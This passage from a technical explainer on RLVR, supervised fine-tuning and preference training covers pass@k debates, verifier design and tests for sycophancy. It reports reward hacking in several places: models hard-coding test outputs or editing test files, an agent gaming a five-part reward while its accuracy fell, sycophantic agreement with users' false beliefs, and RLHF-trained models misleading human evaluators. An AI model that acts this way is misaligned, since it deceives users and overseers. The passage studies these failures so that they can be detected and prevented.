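| 3 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | – |

If all four answers are wrong, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero. The model doesn't learn that 18 was closer than 40, or that the answer was 19. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that only the KL penalty still has an effect on such a group. The model learns nothing from four right answers either, but that matters less.

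A demonstration would help most with the all-wrong group, because SFT can train on a worked solution to a problem the model has never solved. All-wrong groups are common. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of four will be all wrong 96% of the time, and a group of 16 will be 85% of the time. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that a model has the most to learn from problems just beyond its ability, but these are the most likely to produce no signal.

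The check also scores each answer only as a whole. Every token of a passing solution gets the same advantage, so training makes a pointless detour more likely along with the step that solved the problem, and it rewards a lucky guess as much as a sound derivation.

### What DeepSeek achieved without demonstrations

In January 2025 DeepSeek took this approach further with R1-Zero, an experimental model that skipped SFT. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 answers per question. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the reward gave equal weight to getting the correct result and to putting the reasoning and the answer between the right tags.

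On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, R1-Zero's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. Both figures are well above the average human competitor's. Its solutions grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens as it began to check its work and try other approaches. Nobody had fine-tuned it on examples of this, although its pretraining text must have included many examples of people correcting themselves.

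R1-Zero's solutions were also hard to read, and some switched between English and Chinese. The reward didn't penalize either problem. So for R1, the model meant for users, the team started again from the base model and brought back demonstrations, beginning with a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), these included R1-Zero's own solutions, which human annotators had filtered and corrected, much as OpenAI's doctors edited a model's replies.

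*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the version of the work published in *Nature*, gives scores for each stage. IF-Eval tests whether a model follows instructions, and AlpacaEval estimates how often a judge would prefer its replies.

| Stage | AIME 2024 | Chinese olympiad (CNMO) 2024 | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
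| R1-Zero, no demonstrations | 77.9 | 88.1 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| After the first demonstrations | 59.0 | 58.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| After RL on reasoning | 74.0 | 73.9 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| After a larger round of SFT | 78.1 | 77.3 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1, after a final round of RL | 79.8 | 78.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

After training on the first demonstrations, the new model followed instructions far better than R1-Zero but was much worse at competition mathematics. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the small number of demonstrations. Later training closed the gap on the AIME, but R1 finished about nine points below R1-Zero on the Chinese olympiad and about four points below it on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The two models differ in many ways, so the demonstrations may not be the cause.

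In one case the team let a human preference overrule the verifier. They added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. They found that it made the model slightly worse at its tasks, but kept it because people prefer reading one language at a time.

### New ability, or the same answers more often?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that RLVR mostly makes a model more likely to give right answers it could already produce, and adds little that is new. They measured this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will usually fail on a single attempt, but it has a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256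 attempts.

RLVR can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@256. Suppose a model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 1% of the time, and after RLVR it solves A 90% of the time and B never. Averaged over the two problems, its pass@1 has risen from 15.5% to 45%, while its pass@256 has fallen from about 96% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, code and image-based problems. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but their base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts. To check whether the base models were just guessing, the researchers read one model's solutions to 25 school problems it rarely got right, and found at least one sound line of reasoning for 24 of them.

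Six RL algorithms gave similar results, and sampling 32 answers per question instead of 8 helped only slightly. A KL penalty with β = 0.001 barely changed pass@1 but greatly lowered pass@128. Penalizing a model for moving away from the reference policy therefore doesn't necessarily preserve the range of problems it can solve.

Imitation did extend that range. Yue and colleagues tested a small model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's solutions, and it beat its base model at every number of attempts. This is good evidence for demonstrations from a stronger teacher. But R1 had itself learned through RLVR, so the comparison doesn't show how the teacher acquired the abilities it passed on.

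The replies in 2026 mostly accept the measurements and dispute what they mean. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out that if a model solves a problem once in eight tries, its chance of solving it within 256 is almost exactly 1. Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can make the model use fewer kinds of solution and stop solving other problems. In their run, training from the fifth pass through the data to the twentieth raised pass@1 on two benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7% and cut pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

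They also followed the problems that the base model had failed 256 times out of 256. Some became solvable during ordinary RLVR, but a larger number of other problems dropped out, so the total fell. Part of this movement could be luck, since a problem with a 0.1% success rate has a 77% chance of showing no success in 256 tries. A second experiment is harder to explain that way. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no successes in the current group, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. (Under GRPO such groups would teach nothing. Chen and colleagues instead score a wrong answer −1 and skip the comparison with the group, so training pushes the model away from the wrong answers it has tried.)

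Their full method, which gives most weight to these problems, roughly matched the base model at 256 attempts on three benchmarks and beat it by ten points, or three of 30 problems, on the 2025 AIME. This is convincing evidence that RLVR needn't narrow the range of problems a model can solve, but weaker evidence that it adds much. Chen and colleagues also found that accepting a right answer anywhere in the solution, rather than only in the expected place, raised the base model's scores on every benchmark. Some of the apparent gain from short RLVR runs therefore comes from presenting answers better.

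Cai and colleagues added a few demonstrations to reinforcement learning (RL). In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems near the limit of what the model could solve in 256 attempts, fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to them, and then ran GRPO. Across five models, average pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the base models, whereas plain RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The method depends on showing the model solutions it couldn't find, which gives RL successes to reinforce.

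*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) attributes the reversal to earlier SFT. If a model has already seen solutions to the training questions, RL can only refine them. RL applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint improved both pass@1 and pass@32. Earlier SFT can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues saw the reversal in mathematics tests on base models with no SFT stage, mostly with more than 32 attempts.

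By November 2026, the most useful account was that gains and losses happen together. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small Qwen model on easy, hard or mixed mathematics problems and measured pass@128.

| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.8 | 53.9 | 94.3 |
| Easy | 66.4 | 49.2 | 92.5 |
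| All | 67.9 | 48.8 | 93.2 |
| Hard | 69.9 | 53.0 | 94.5 |

Training on hard problems did the least damage and sometimes helped a little. When Nguyen and colleagues trained on them for four times as long, the model continued to solve more of the problems the starting model had failed to solve, but it lost the ability to solve easier ones and its overall score fell. Other researchers have seen clear gains on a kind of task where the starting model can do almost nothing, possibly because it has little ability to lose there.

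Training is most likely to make a model lose the ability to solve problems it solves only occasionally. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that ordinary RLVR can cause this loss because a small group of samples often contains no right answer to reinforce. It recommends keeping the model close to its original behaviour on those prompts. Some researchers remain sceptical, and *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changed the model's final outputs but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally. Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, and from much shorter training than the largest developers can run.

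How much the dispute matters depends on how people will use the model. Someone who gets one answer per question benefits when a correct answer becomes more likely, whether or not the model could have produced it before. But a team that can run the verifier on every output may do better with the base model's wider range of answers, because the team can sample 256 of them and keep one that passes.

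### Two experiments that point in opposite directions

The dispute is about how RLVR compares with the model it starts from. A team that already has expert demonstrations needs to know what RLVR adds after SFT, and the results of two experiments from late 2026 differ widely on this.

For *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Sagtani and Garg (2026) built 1,877 artificial puzzles about failed training jobs on GPUs, the chips that run AI. Each puzzle gives the model a broken configuration and log extracts. The model must name the fault, calculate quantities such as the true batch size, and correct the settings. A program scores the answer and awards partial credit. Sagtani and Garg fine-tuned a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on 1,200 correct solutions, then trained it for 60 steps with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method.

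SFT raised the average score on the hard puzzles from 0.309 to 0.828, while GRPO without demonstrations reached only 0.325. Applying GRPO after SFT added 0.22 points out of 100 on the 180 puzzles in the main comparison, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.51. It added 0.33 points on puzzles with unfamiliar wording and variations, with an interval just above zero. Sagtani and Garg fixed these comparisons and the wording of their conclusions before the main run, so they couldn't change them afterwards to make the results look better.

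In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) created false mathematical statements by removing one condition from each of a set of true theorems. For example, every prime number greater than 2 is odd, but without "greater than 2" the statement is false, and the number 2 is a counterexample. The model had to produce a counterexample, and a program checked that it met the remaining conditions but not the conclusion.

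Fine-tuning a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on 1,000 correct examples raised the share of its answers in the right format from 45% to 100%, but its success rate rose only from 30% to 35%, which could be chance. The share of answers that met a claim's conditions but didn't break its conclusion rose from 1% to 31%. The model had learned what a counterexample looks like, but not reliably how to make one that works. Training with GRPO then raised the success rate to 50%.

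Imitation also made the model worse at recognising true theorems. When Zouak and colleagues gave the models true theorems in the same style of prompt, the original recognised 27% as true and the fine-tuned one recognised none. The original scored low mainly because it often ran out of space before giving an answer. After GRPO with a reward for complete success only, recognition averaged 66% across four training runs. With partial credit for meeting some of the conditions, it averaged 33%, although the two GRPO versions were about equally good at finding counterexamples.

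The reward for declining to give a counterexample explains the difference. Under the partial-credit scheme, a well-formed but wrong counterexample could earn up to 0.35, while declining earned −0.20. Under the simpler scheme, a wrong counterexample and declining both earned 0, so the model could learn to decline when it had no good counterexample. This helped it on true theorems, even though it saw none in training.

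The two studies' results differ partly because of the quality of their demonstrations. Sagtani and Garg's solutions came from the program that generated the puzzles, so they were all correct and covered the same kinds of fault as the test. Zouak and colleagues' examples were also correct, but every statement in them was false, so the model never saw when to hold back. Adding some true theorems might have prevented the collapse without any RL. The study is evidence against one-sided demonstrations more than against imitation in general.

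The errors left after SFT also differed. On 95 of the 160 hard puzzles that Sagtani and Garg's model hadn't mastered, its three answers all got the same score, usually because it missed the same item each time. GRPO learns by comparing scores within a group of answers, so it has little to learn from such groups. Zouak and colleagues' fine-tuned model succeeded on 35% of statements with one attempt and 64% with eight, so many groups would have contained both successes and failures. GRPO raised the one-attempt rate by 15 points, but the eight-attempt rate rose only to 67% or 68%. As Yue and colleagues would expect, RL mainly made the model more reliable at finding counterexamples it could already find sometimes.

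Training length is another possible explanation. Zouak and colleagues ran about 1,750 steps of GRPO, nearly 30 times as many as Sagtani and Garg, who say that longer training is the change most likely to alter their result. Before running RL, a team can get some idea of which case it resembles by sampling eight answers to each of 100 problems from its SFT model and counting how many groups of eight contain different scores. If few do, better demonstrations that target the model's persistent errors will probably help more than RL.

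### A proof with no expert solution to copy

Experts can't demonstrate a solution to an unsolved problem, but a proof checker can still verify a model's attempt. If the model writes its proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, developers can reward it for a valid proof that no expert has written.

A mathematician would have no grounds to reject a proof that the checker has accepted just because it seems strange or ugly, just as a Go professional couldn't reject a winning move for that reason. But a new proof wouldn't settle the dispute over whether training adds ability, because a long search with a reliable checker can find a very rare answer even if training didn't make that answer more likely.

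A proof can also help people understand why a theorem is true, which a pass-or-fail reward doesn't measure. Suppose one proof of a theorem runs to 30 pages and introduces an idea that other mathematicians can use, and another runs to millions of lines that nobody will read. Lean accepts both, so they get the same reward, and it doesn't train the model to prefer the first. A checker can overrule an expert about whether a theorem is true, but mathematicians' own proofs are still useful demonstrations of what is worth teaching.

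### Why a test suite is weaker than a proof checker

When Lean accepts a proof, the theorem holds in every case it covers. People mainly still need to check that the formal statement means what they intended. A test suite checks only whether a program gives the expected outputs on particular inputs.

Suppose the hospital wants a program that moves appointments by a given number of days, and its three tests all use dates in the middle of May. A program that gives every month 31 days passes. So does one that only returns the three expected outputs, stored in advance. A programmer writing a demonstration would have handled February correctly without being told to, so the demonstration contains information that the tests lack.

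More tests help, but a program that fails on one input in 50 will still pass 20 random tests about two-thirds of the time. RL makes the problem worse because it searches for whatever passes. If hard-coding the outputs is easier to find than a correct method, samples that do it will get a positive advantage within their group and become more common in later groups. An agent with access to the test files may also learn to pass by editing them.

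Prompts can also give away the answers that a program checks. In an early version of Sagtani and Garg's puzzles, the prompts contained clues to the solution, and a simple keyword-matching program got a perfect score. After the researchers removed the clues, the same program scored 0.296. A team should test the verifier with simple shortcuts like this before training a model that will search for them much harder, since the test takes almost no effort.

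Another language model wrote Zouak and colleagues' checkers, so they needed a different kind of scrutiny. One of the researchers reviewed 177 of the checkers' decisions on the trained models' answers. Of 101 accepted counterexamples, 99 were valid, and of 76 rejected ones, 74 were invalid. The review showed no sign that the models had learned to exploit the checkers. An error rate of 2% is reassuring if the mistakes are scattered, but if a checker always accepts one particular kind of wrong answer, RL may train the model to produce that kind. Auditing the checker on the trained model's answers, as they did, is therefore more informative than auditing it on ordinary examples.

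A reward that checks the answer correctly can also go wrong when the team adds other terms to it. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes training an agent to answer questions by searching for information. The reward was the sum of five terms. One measured how closely the answer matched the right one, and another rewarded answers that drew on the retrieved text. The other three penalised excessive searching, repeated queries and badly formed commands.

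Around step 500, the training score was rising and the agent answered 26.8% of held-out questions exactly right. By step 1,000, the training score had reached about 0.50, but held-out accuracy had fallen to 19.9%. The agent looked tidy and economical because it made about one search per question and its answers matched the retrieved text well. Around step 1,300, the run collapsed. Verma first suspected that the length limit was cutting off answers and doubled it, but the run collapsed again.

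The agent could score on the other four parts of the reward even when its answer was wrong, so it could give up correctness and make up the difference there. Changing the weights would only have changed how much it had to gain on those parts to compensate. Verma instead multiplied the four parts by a number that is zero for a completely wrong answer and grows as the answer improves, and reports that this stopped the reward hacking. Zouak and colleagues' partial credit had a similar flaw, since it rewarded answers for looking like counterexamples.

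Rewarding only correct answers works poorly on a task where almost every attempt fails, because nearly every group will contain only wrong answers and GRPO will have no differences in reward to learn from. For such tasks, Verma suggests starting with easier problems, doing a round of SFT on demonstrations, or giving partial credit after all.

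## Testing a reward for bias towards pleasing answers

A patient whose appointment has moved from 7 May to 14 May tells the hospital's chat assistant that she's fairly sure it is still on the 7th. The reply "Yes, see you on the 7th" would fail a check against an answer key, but a reward model trained on people's choices might score it well, because people like to hear that they're right. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or sound advice. A clerk writing a demonstration would give the new date. If the assistant follows the reward model instead of the clerk's demonstration, the patient turns up a week early.

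A team can look for this bias before training, which takes less work than finding it after release, as OpenAI did with an update to GPT-4o in 2025.

### Which traits training makes more common

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on a reward makes an unwanted trait more common. Their result follows from the reweighting formula. Let g be 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if it doesn't. The best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by a weight w = exp(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. After training, the share of answers with the trait is therefore E[g·w]/E[w], where both averages are over the starting policy's answers. Subtracting the starting share, E[g], leaves

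change in share = Cov(g, w) / E[w]

The covariance is positive when answers with the trait tend to have larger weights than answers without it. E[w] is always positive, so the trait becomes more common exactly when the covariance is positive. This applies to any trait a team can label, including length and hedging. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of the β in this reference, so a larger value in their paper means a weaker penalty.)

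For agreement with a mistake, this means comparing the average weight of agreeing answers with that of corrections. Suppose the model agrees with the patient's wrong date 30% of the time, and agreeing answers all score 0.5 higher than corrections. At β = 0.25, each agreeing answer gets e² ≈ 7.4 times the weight of a correction, so training raises the share of agreeing answers to 0.30 × 7.4 / (0.30 × 7.4 + 0.70), or about 76%. If agreeing answers score 0.5 lower instead, their share falls to about 5% with the same training method and β.

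When β is large, training moves the policy only a little, and comparing average scores is enough to tell which kind of answer will become more common. At smaller β, rare answers with very high scores can reverse the result. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 0.5, while 19 in 20 corrections score 0 and the other scores 2. Corrections average only 0.1, so the averages suggest that agreement will rise. At β = 1 it does, from 30% to 35%. But at β = 0.25 it falls to 2%, because the few high-scoring corrections become much more common. Similarly, a few very high-scoring agreeing answers can make agreement rise even when corrections have the higher average. A team should therefore compare average weights at the β it plans to use, as well as average scores.

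Shapira and colleagues add that a model already confident of the facts is at little risk, because it almost never agrees with the mistake and so there is little agreement to amplify. This holds only if β isn't too low. With the same gap of 0.5, a model that starts by agreeing 1% of the time ends up agreeing 7% of the time at β = 0.25, but 60% at β = 0.1.

### How judges create the gap

The reward model learns its bias from comparisons between an answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the judges' choices, the average reward gap between the two answers equals the average log-odds that judges pick the agreeing one.

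Counting how often agreeing answers win can therefore mislead. Suppose they win 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but in the tenth the judges pick the correction 99% of the time, perhaps because the mistake is dangerous. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average log-odds of winning is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.6, or about −0.09, so the reward slightly favours correction on average.

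Judges may prefer agreement because it seems kind, or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that the second cause is strongest when people rate answers to their own questions, as many chat users do. If they're right, the hospital shouldn't train its assistant on patients' ratings of replies to their own questions. The patient who believes the date is 7 May is the person least able to spot the error, and a clerk with the letter in front of her would judge the reply better.

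### Matched answers

The theorem suggests a test that needs a reward model but no training run:

1. Collect questions in which the user states a false belief, and record the right answer to each.
2. For each question, write several answers that agree with the user and several that correct the mistake, with similar length, tone and detail.
3. Score them all with the reward model and compare the averages for the two groups.
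4. Count the questions on which agreement wins, and record the size of each gap, divided by β.
5. Repeat with users who state the correct belief, where agreement ought to win.

Shapira and colleagues tested three public reward models in much this way, using questions from general-knowledge benchmarks. In some, the user suggested a wrong answer, and in others the user challenged the model's first answer with "Are you sure?" For each question, they generated 64 agreeing answers by instructing a model to support the user's view, and 64 corrections by instructing it to put accuracy first. The agreeing answers had a higher average score than the corrections on roughly 30% to 40% of questions. The share was similar for all three reward models, which ranged from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

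They then checked whether the gap predicted behaviour. For each question, an SFT model wrote N answers and the reward model picked the highest-scoring one. Increasing N made the chosen answer more likely to be sycophantic on questions where agreement had scored better, and more likely to be a correction on the others.

This is partly expected, because the same reward model measured the gap and picked the winners. But a different model had written the answers used to measure the gap, so the bias wasn't specific to one model's way of writing. Shapira and colleagues also found that the SFT model was more sycophantic over the full set of questions after further training by reinforcement learning.

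The 30% to 40% figure may partly reflect style. The instructions to support the user probably produced warmer answers, and Shapira and colleagues didn't control for length or strength of feeling. Some questions also had no false belief to correct, such as one where the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue. The reward models are small by the standards of the largest developers, so the figure is weak evidence about the rewards behind today's leading assistants.

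If "Yes, the 7th, we look forward to seeing you!" scores higher than "No, 14 May", the reward model may just be penalising curtness. To separate tone from agreement, the hospital team should also write a warm correction and a curt agreement, and compare all four answers. With 200 questions, a measured share of 35% has a margin of error of about 7 points either way. That is precise enough to show a serious problem but not to rank two similar reward models.

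### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

If the test finds a bias, the team can try to collect better comparisons or correct the reward directly. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. It subtracts a penalty λ from every agreeing answer to a user who is mistaken:

λ = β · log(average weight of agreeing answers / average weight of corrections)

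If the ratio is below 1, training would reduce agreement anyway, so the penalty is zero. In the example where agreement rose to 76%, the ratio is e², so λ = 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, which exactly cancels the advantage. Among all policies that agree no more often than the starting model, the one trained with this penalty is closest in KL divergence to what the uncorrected reward would have produced, so it keeps as much as possible of what else the judges taught the model.

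The penalty keeps agreement at its starting level of 30% but doesn't lower it. A separate λ for every question would take a lot of computation and might not work on new questions, so Shapira and colleagues also describe a single penalty for all questions, which limits agreement only on average.

Both versions require detecting when the user is mistaken and when an answer agrees with the mistake. Agreement can be hard to detect because an answer can endorse a false belief by leaving out facts that contradict it. Suppose 30% of answers agree before training, and the detector catches the obvious 80% of them but misses the subtle 20%, so measured agreement is 24%. With λ = 0.5, training no longer favours obvious agreement but still multiplies the weight of subtle agreement by 7.4. True agreement rises to 49% while measured agreement falls to 17%, so a team relying on the detector would conclude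 that the penalty had worked.

For this reason, someone should read a sample of the trained model's answers without using the detector. Shapira and colleagues didn't test their penalty in training. They cite earlier experiments by Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy by subtracting an agreement signal when choosing among several answers. Penalising agreement undoubtedly reduces it, but it remains to be shown how much of the benefit of preference training survives.

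### Wrong answers that convince people

Sycophancy usually means telling people what they already believe. A reward learned from people's approval could also teach a model to make its own wrong answers more convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with about 150 hours of human evaluation.

One task was to choose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argue for the choice. The other was to write a program for a difficult coding problem. For both, the researchers started with a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned from demonstrations, then trained it with reinforcement learning. For the question task, they tried two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar arguments and one on general chat preferences. For the coding task, the reward was whether the program passed the two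 easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly wrote a few simple tests of their own.

Then 35 experienced readers judged the arguments, with three minutes for each, and 10 engineering and computer science students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. They didn't know whether an answer came from before or after the reward training, and they earned more for correct judgments.

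| Reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers that people accepted, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The model's correctness barely changed after training. Evaluators used the full three minutes on passages both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the later programs, so they weren't putting in less effort. The trained model invented more plausible statistics and contradicted itself less when defending a wrong answer. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the model became more accurate and its errors misled people far less often.

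They presented this as the result of ordinary training practice, but Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. After examining the code, they concluded that major bugs may explain much of the result. During training, the model's input included only about the first tenth of a typical passage, which usually wasn't enough to determine the answer. The reward models' input included none of the passage, so they could score an argument only on how convincing it sounded.

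Chandna and colleagues corrected the general-reward experiment on passages. They supplied the full text, switched to a model that could read it, and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy then rose with the reward. When they withheld the full text again but kept the other changes, accuracy was much lower but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text was not the only cause of the original result. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or correct the other two experiments. The original team replied that hurried people can't check a long article either, and that they had withheld it from the task-specific reward model on purpose.

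The human results still show that people with limited time accepted these wrong answers more often, but they are weak evidence about how often well-run preference training has this effect. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) adds some support from a separate experiment, in which RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to over 80%. RLHF also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements).

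A judge or reward model that isn't given the evidence can reward an answer only for the impression it makes. If the hospital's reward model scores summaries without access to the letters, a confident "15 May" will score as well as a confident "14 May". Before training, the team should change the date in the letter but not in the summary, and check that the summary's score drops.

### Does preference training deserve the blame?

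*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) challenged the view, which the evidence above suggests, that learned preferences make models sycophantic and demonstrations keep them honest. It tested models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. Three tests measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when a user argued back, how often it agreed with a user's stated opinion, and how readily it validated people who asked for personal advice. Higher scores mean more sycophancy.

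| Test | Model | Pretrained | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up a correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Agreeing with opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
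| Validating people who ask for advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In every row, the SFT model's score was at least 92% of the preference-trained model's. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points in those four, and the average change across all nine was close to zero. SFT had a much larger effect on the advice test, adding 27 to 35 points. The largest rise after SFT came from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which added 11.7 points to OLMo 3's agreement with opinions.

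Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They found a pattern of internal activity that separates a model's agreeing answers from its disagreeing ones, then measured how strongly each training example produced it. On average, SFT examples produced it about as strongly as preference examples, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples. The four highest-scoring datasets for each model were all SFT data. This suggests that those datasets caused the behaviour but doesn't prove it. The highest-scoring examples often contained words such as "glad" and "fun", so the pattern may partly measure cheerfulness.

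These results are strong evidence against treating the SFT model as a neutral starting point, but weaker evidence in defence of human preferences. Stronger models that had already been through preference training wrote much of the SFT data, so some of the sycophancy may have come indirectly from preferences. A preliminary check on one set of human preferences didn't support this explanation, but can't rule it out. Yang and colleagues also found that preferred answers showed the sycophantic pattern more strongly than rejected ones in all three model families.

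The percentages also make some large changes look small, because an SFT model that already agrees with the user most of the time leaves little room for an increase. Preference training raised Tülu 3's agreement with opinions from 84.8% to 92.0%, so the SFT model already had 92% of the final score. But the share of answers that disagreed with the user fell by nearly half, from 15.2% to 8.0%.

### Two behaviours with one name

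Researchers disagree about whether sycophancy comes from pretraining, SFT or preference training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, argue that part of the disagreement comes from counting how often a model changes its answer. That count mixes the user's influence with how strongly the model favored its answer beforehand.

Suppose a pretrained model favours the correct date over the wrong one by 1 in log-odds, or 73% to 27%, and further training raises that lead to 4, or 98% to 2%. A patient who says "I think it's the 7th" shifts both models by 2 towards the wrong date. Only the pretrained model changes its answer, although the patient influenced both equally. Counting changed answers would therefore make it look as if training had removed the bias. If the later model favoured a wrong date by the same large lead, it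 would also keep that answer when a patient correctly disagreed.

Yao and colleagues measured the lead and the movement separately in 13 open models from five families, using multiple-choice questions. When a claim appeared in the prompt before the question, even the pretrained models moved towards it, and an expert's claim moved them more than an unreliable stranger's. Much of this movement was not deference, because a sentence that merely mentioned one of the options had between half and all of the effect of a professor endorsing it.

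The models' tendency to give in when a user disagreed had a different origin. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the pretrained models mostly kept their answers. Every model with further training gave in more often than its pretrained version at similar levels of certainty. The tendency had already appeared after SFT, and preference training then reduced it in Tülu 3 and increased it in OLMo 2.

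Naming a wrong alternative was even more effective. When the user suggested one after the model had answered, the models with further training adopted it on 61% to 100% of the questions they had got right. Most switched nearly as often from firm answers as from shaky ones, though Qwen2.5 kept most of its firmest answers. The models had 7 to 8 billion parameters and answered with a single letter, so models that reason before replying may behave differently. But the result gives the hospital a reason to run two tests, one where the patient's first message contains the wrong date and one where she disputes the assistant's correct reply.

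### When agreeing is the right answer

If the patient correctly says her appointment is on 14 May, the assistant should agree. A test that counts all agreement as sycophancy would penalise that answer. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore graded agreement by whether the user's claim deserved it. They applied this grading to three collections of human comparisons and measured how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other, minus how often it was less agreeable.

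| Human comparisons | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, paid workers playing the user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena, volunteers rating chat replies | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment, annotators from five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement was weak, and much of it occurred where agreement was appropriate. An important exception was Chatbot Arena, where raters clearly favoured answers that sided with users who made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, such as a poor excuse for treating someone badly. Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred answers that did not. The three groups rated different conversations under different instructions, so the contrast may not be due to differences between the raters.

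Even a weak preference for agreement can matter when β is low. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%. If a reward model learned this as a flat bonus for agreement, the bonus would be log(35.5/24.9), or about 0.35. At β = 0.25, this would raise agreement from 30% to 64%. A good reward model would make the bonus depend on whether the user is right. The matched-answer test checks this if it includes both users who are right and users who are wrong.

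Replacing human judges with an AI judge and a rubric doesn't remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write rubrics for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, chosen because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. The social harmony rubric rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They trained copies of a small Llama model on these rubrics, and others on rubrics that rewarded the opposite of each value. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% in the first group and 36.9% in the second. The difference was small, but it went in the same direction for all 20 values and grew during training. Randomly chosen values had no consistent effect.

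Text in the prompt can also make a trained model more likely to agree with the user. Across 14 models, placing a short profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points. If the hospital's assistant will see patients' records, the team should test the trained model with those records in the prompt.

### Why the theorem and the averages can both hold

Shapira and colleagues proved that training increases agreement when the reward favours it. They did not prove that rewards generally favour agreement, and in their test, corrections scored higher on most questions. Suppose agreement scores 0.5 higher than correction on 35% of questions and 0.5 lower on the rest, and the SFT model initially agrees with 30% of mistakes in both groups.

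| β | Agreement where the reward favours it | Agreement where the reward favours correction | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 41% | 21% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 14% | 28% |
| 0.25 | 76% | 5% | 30% |
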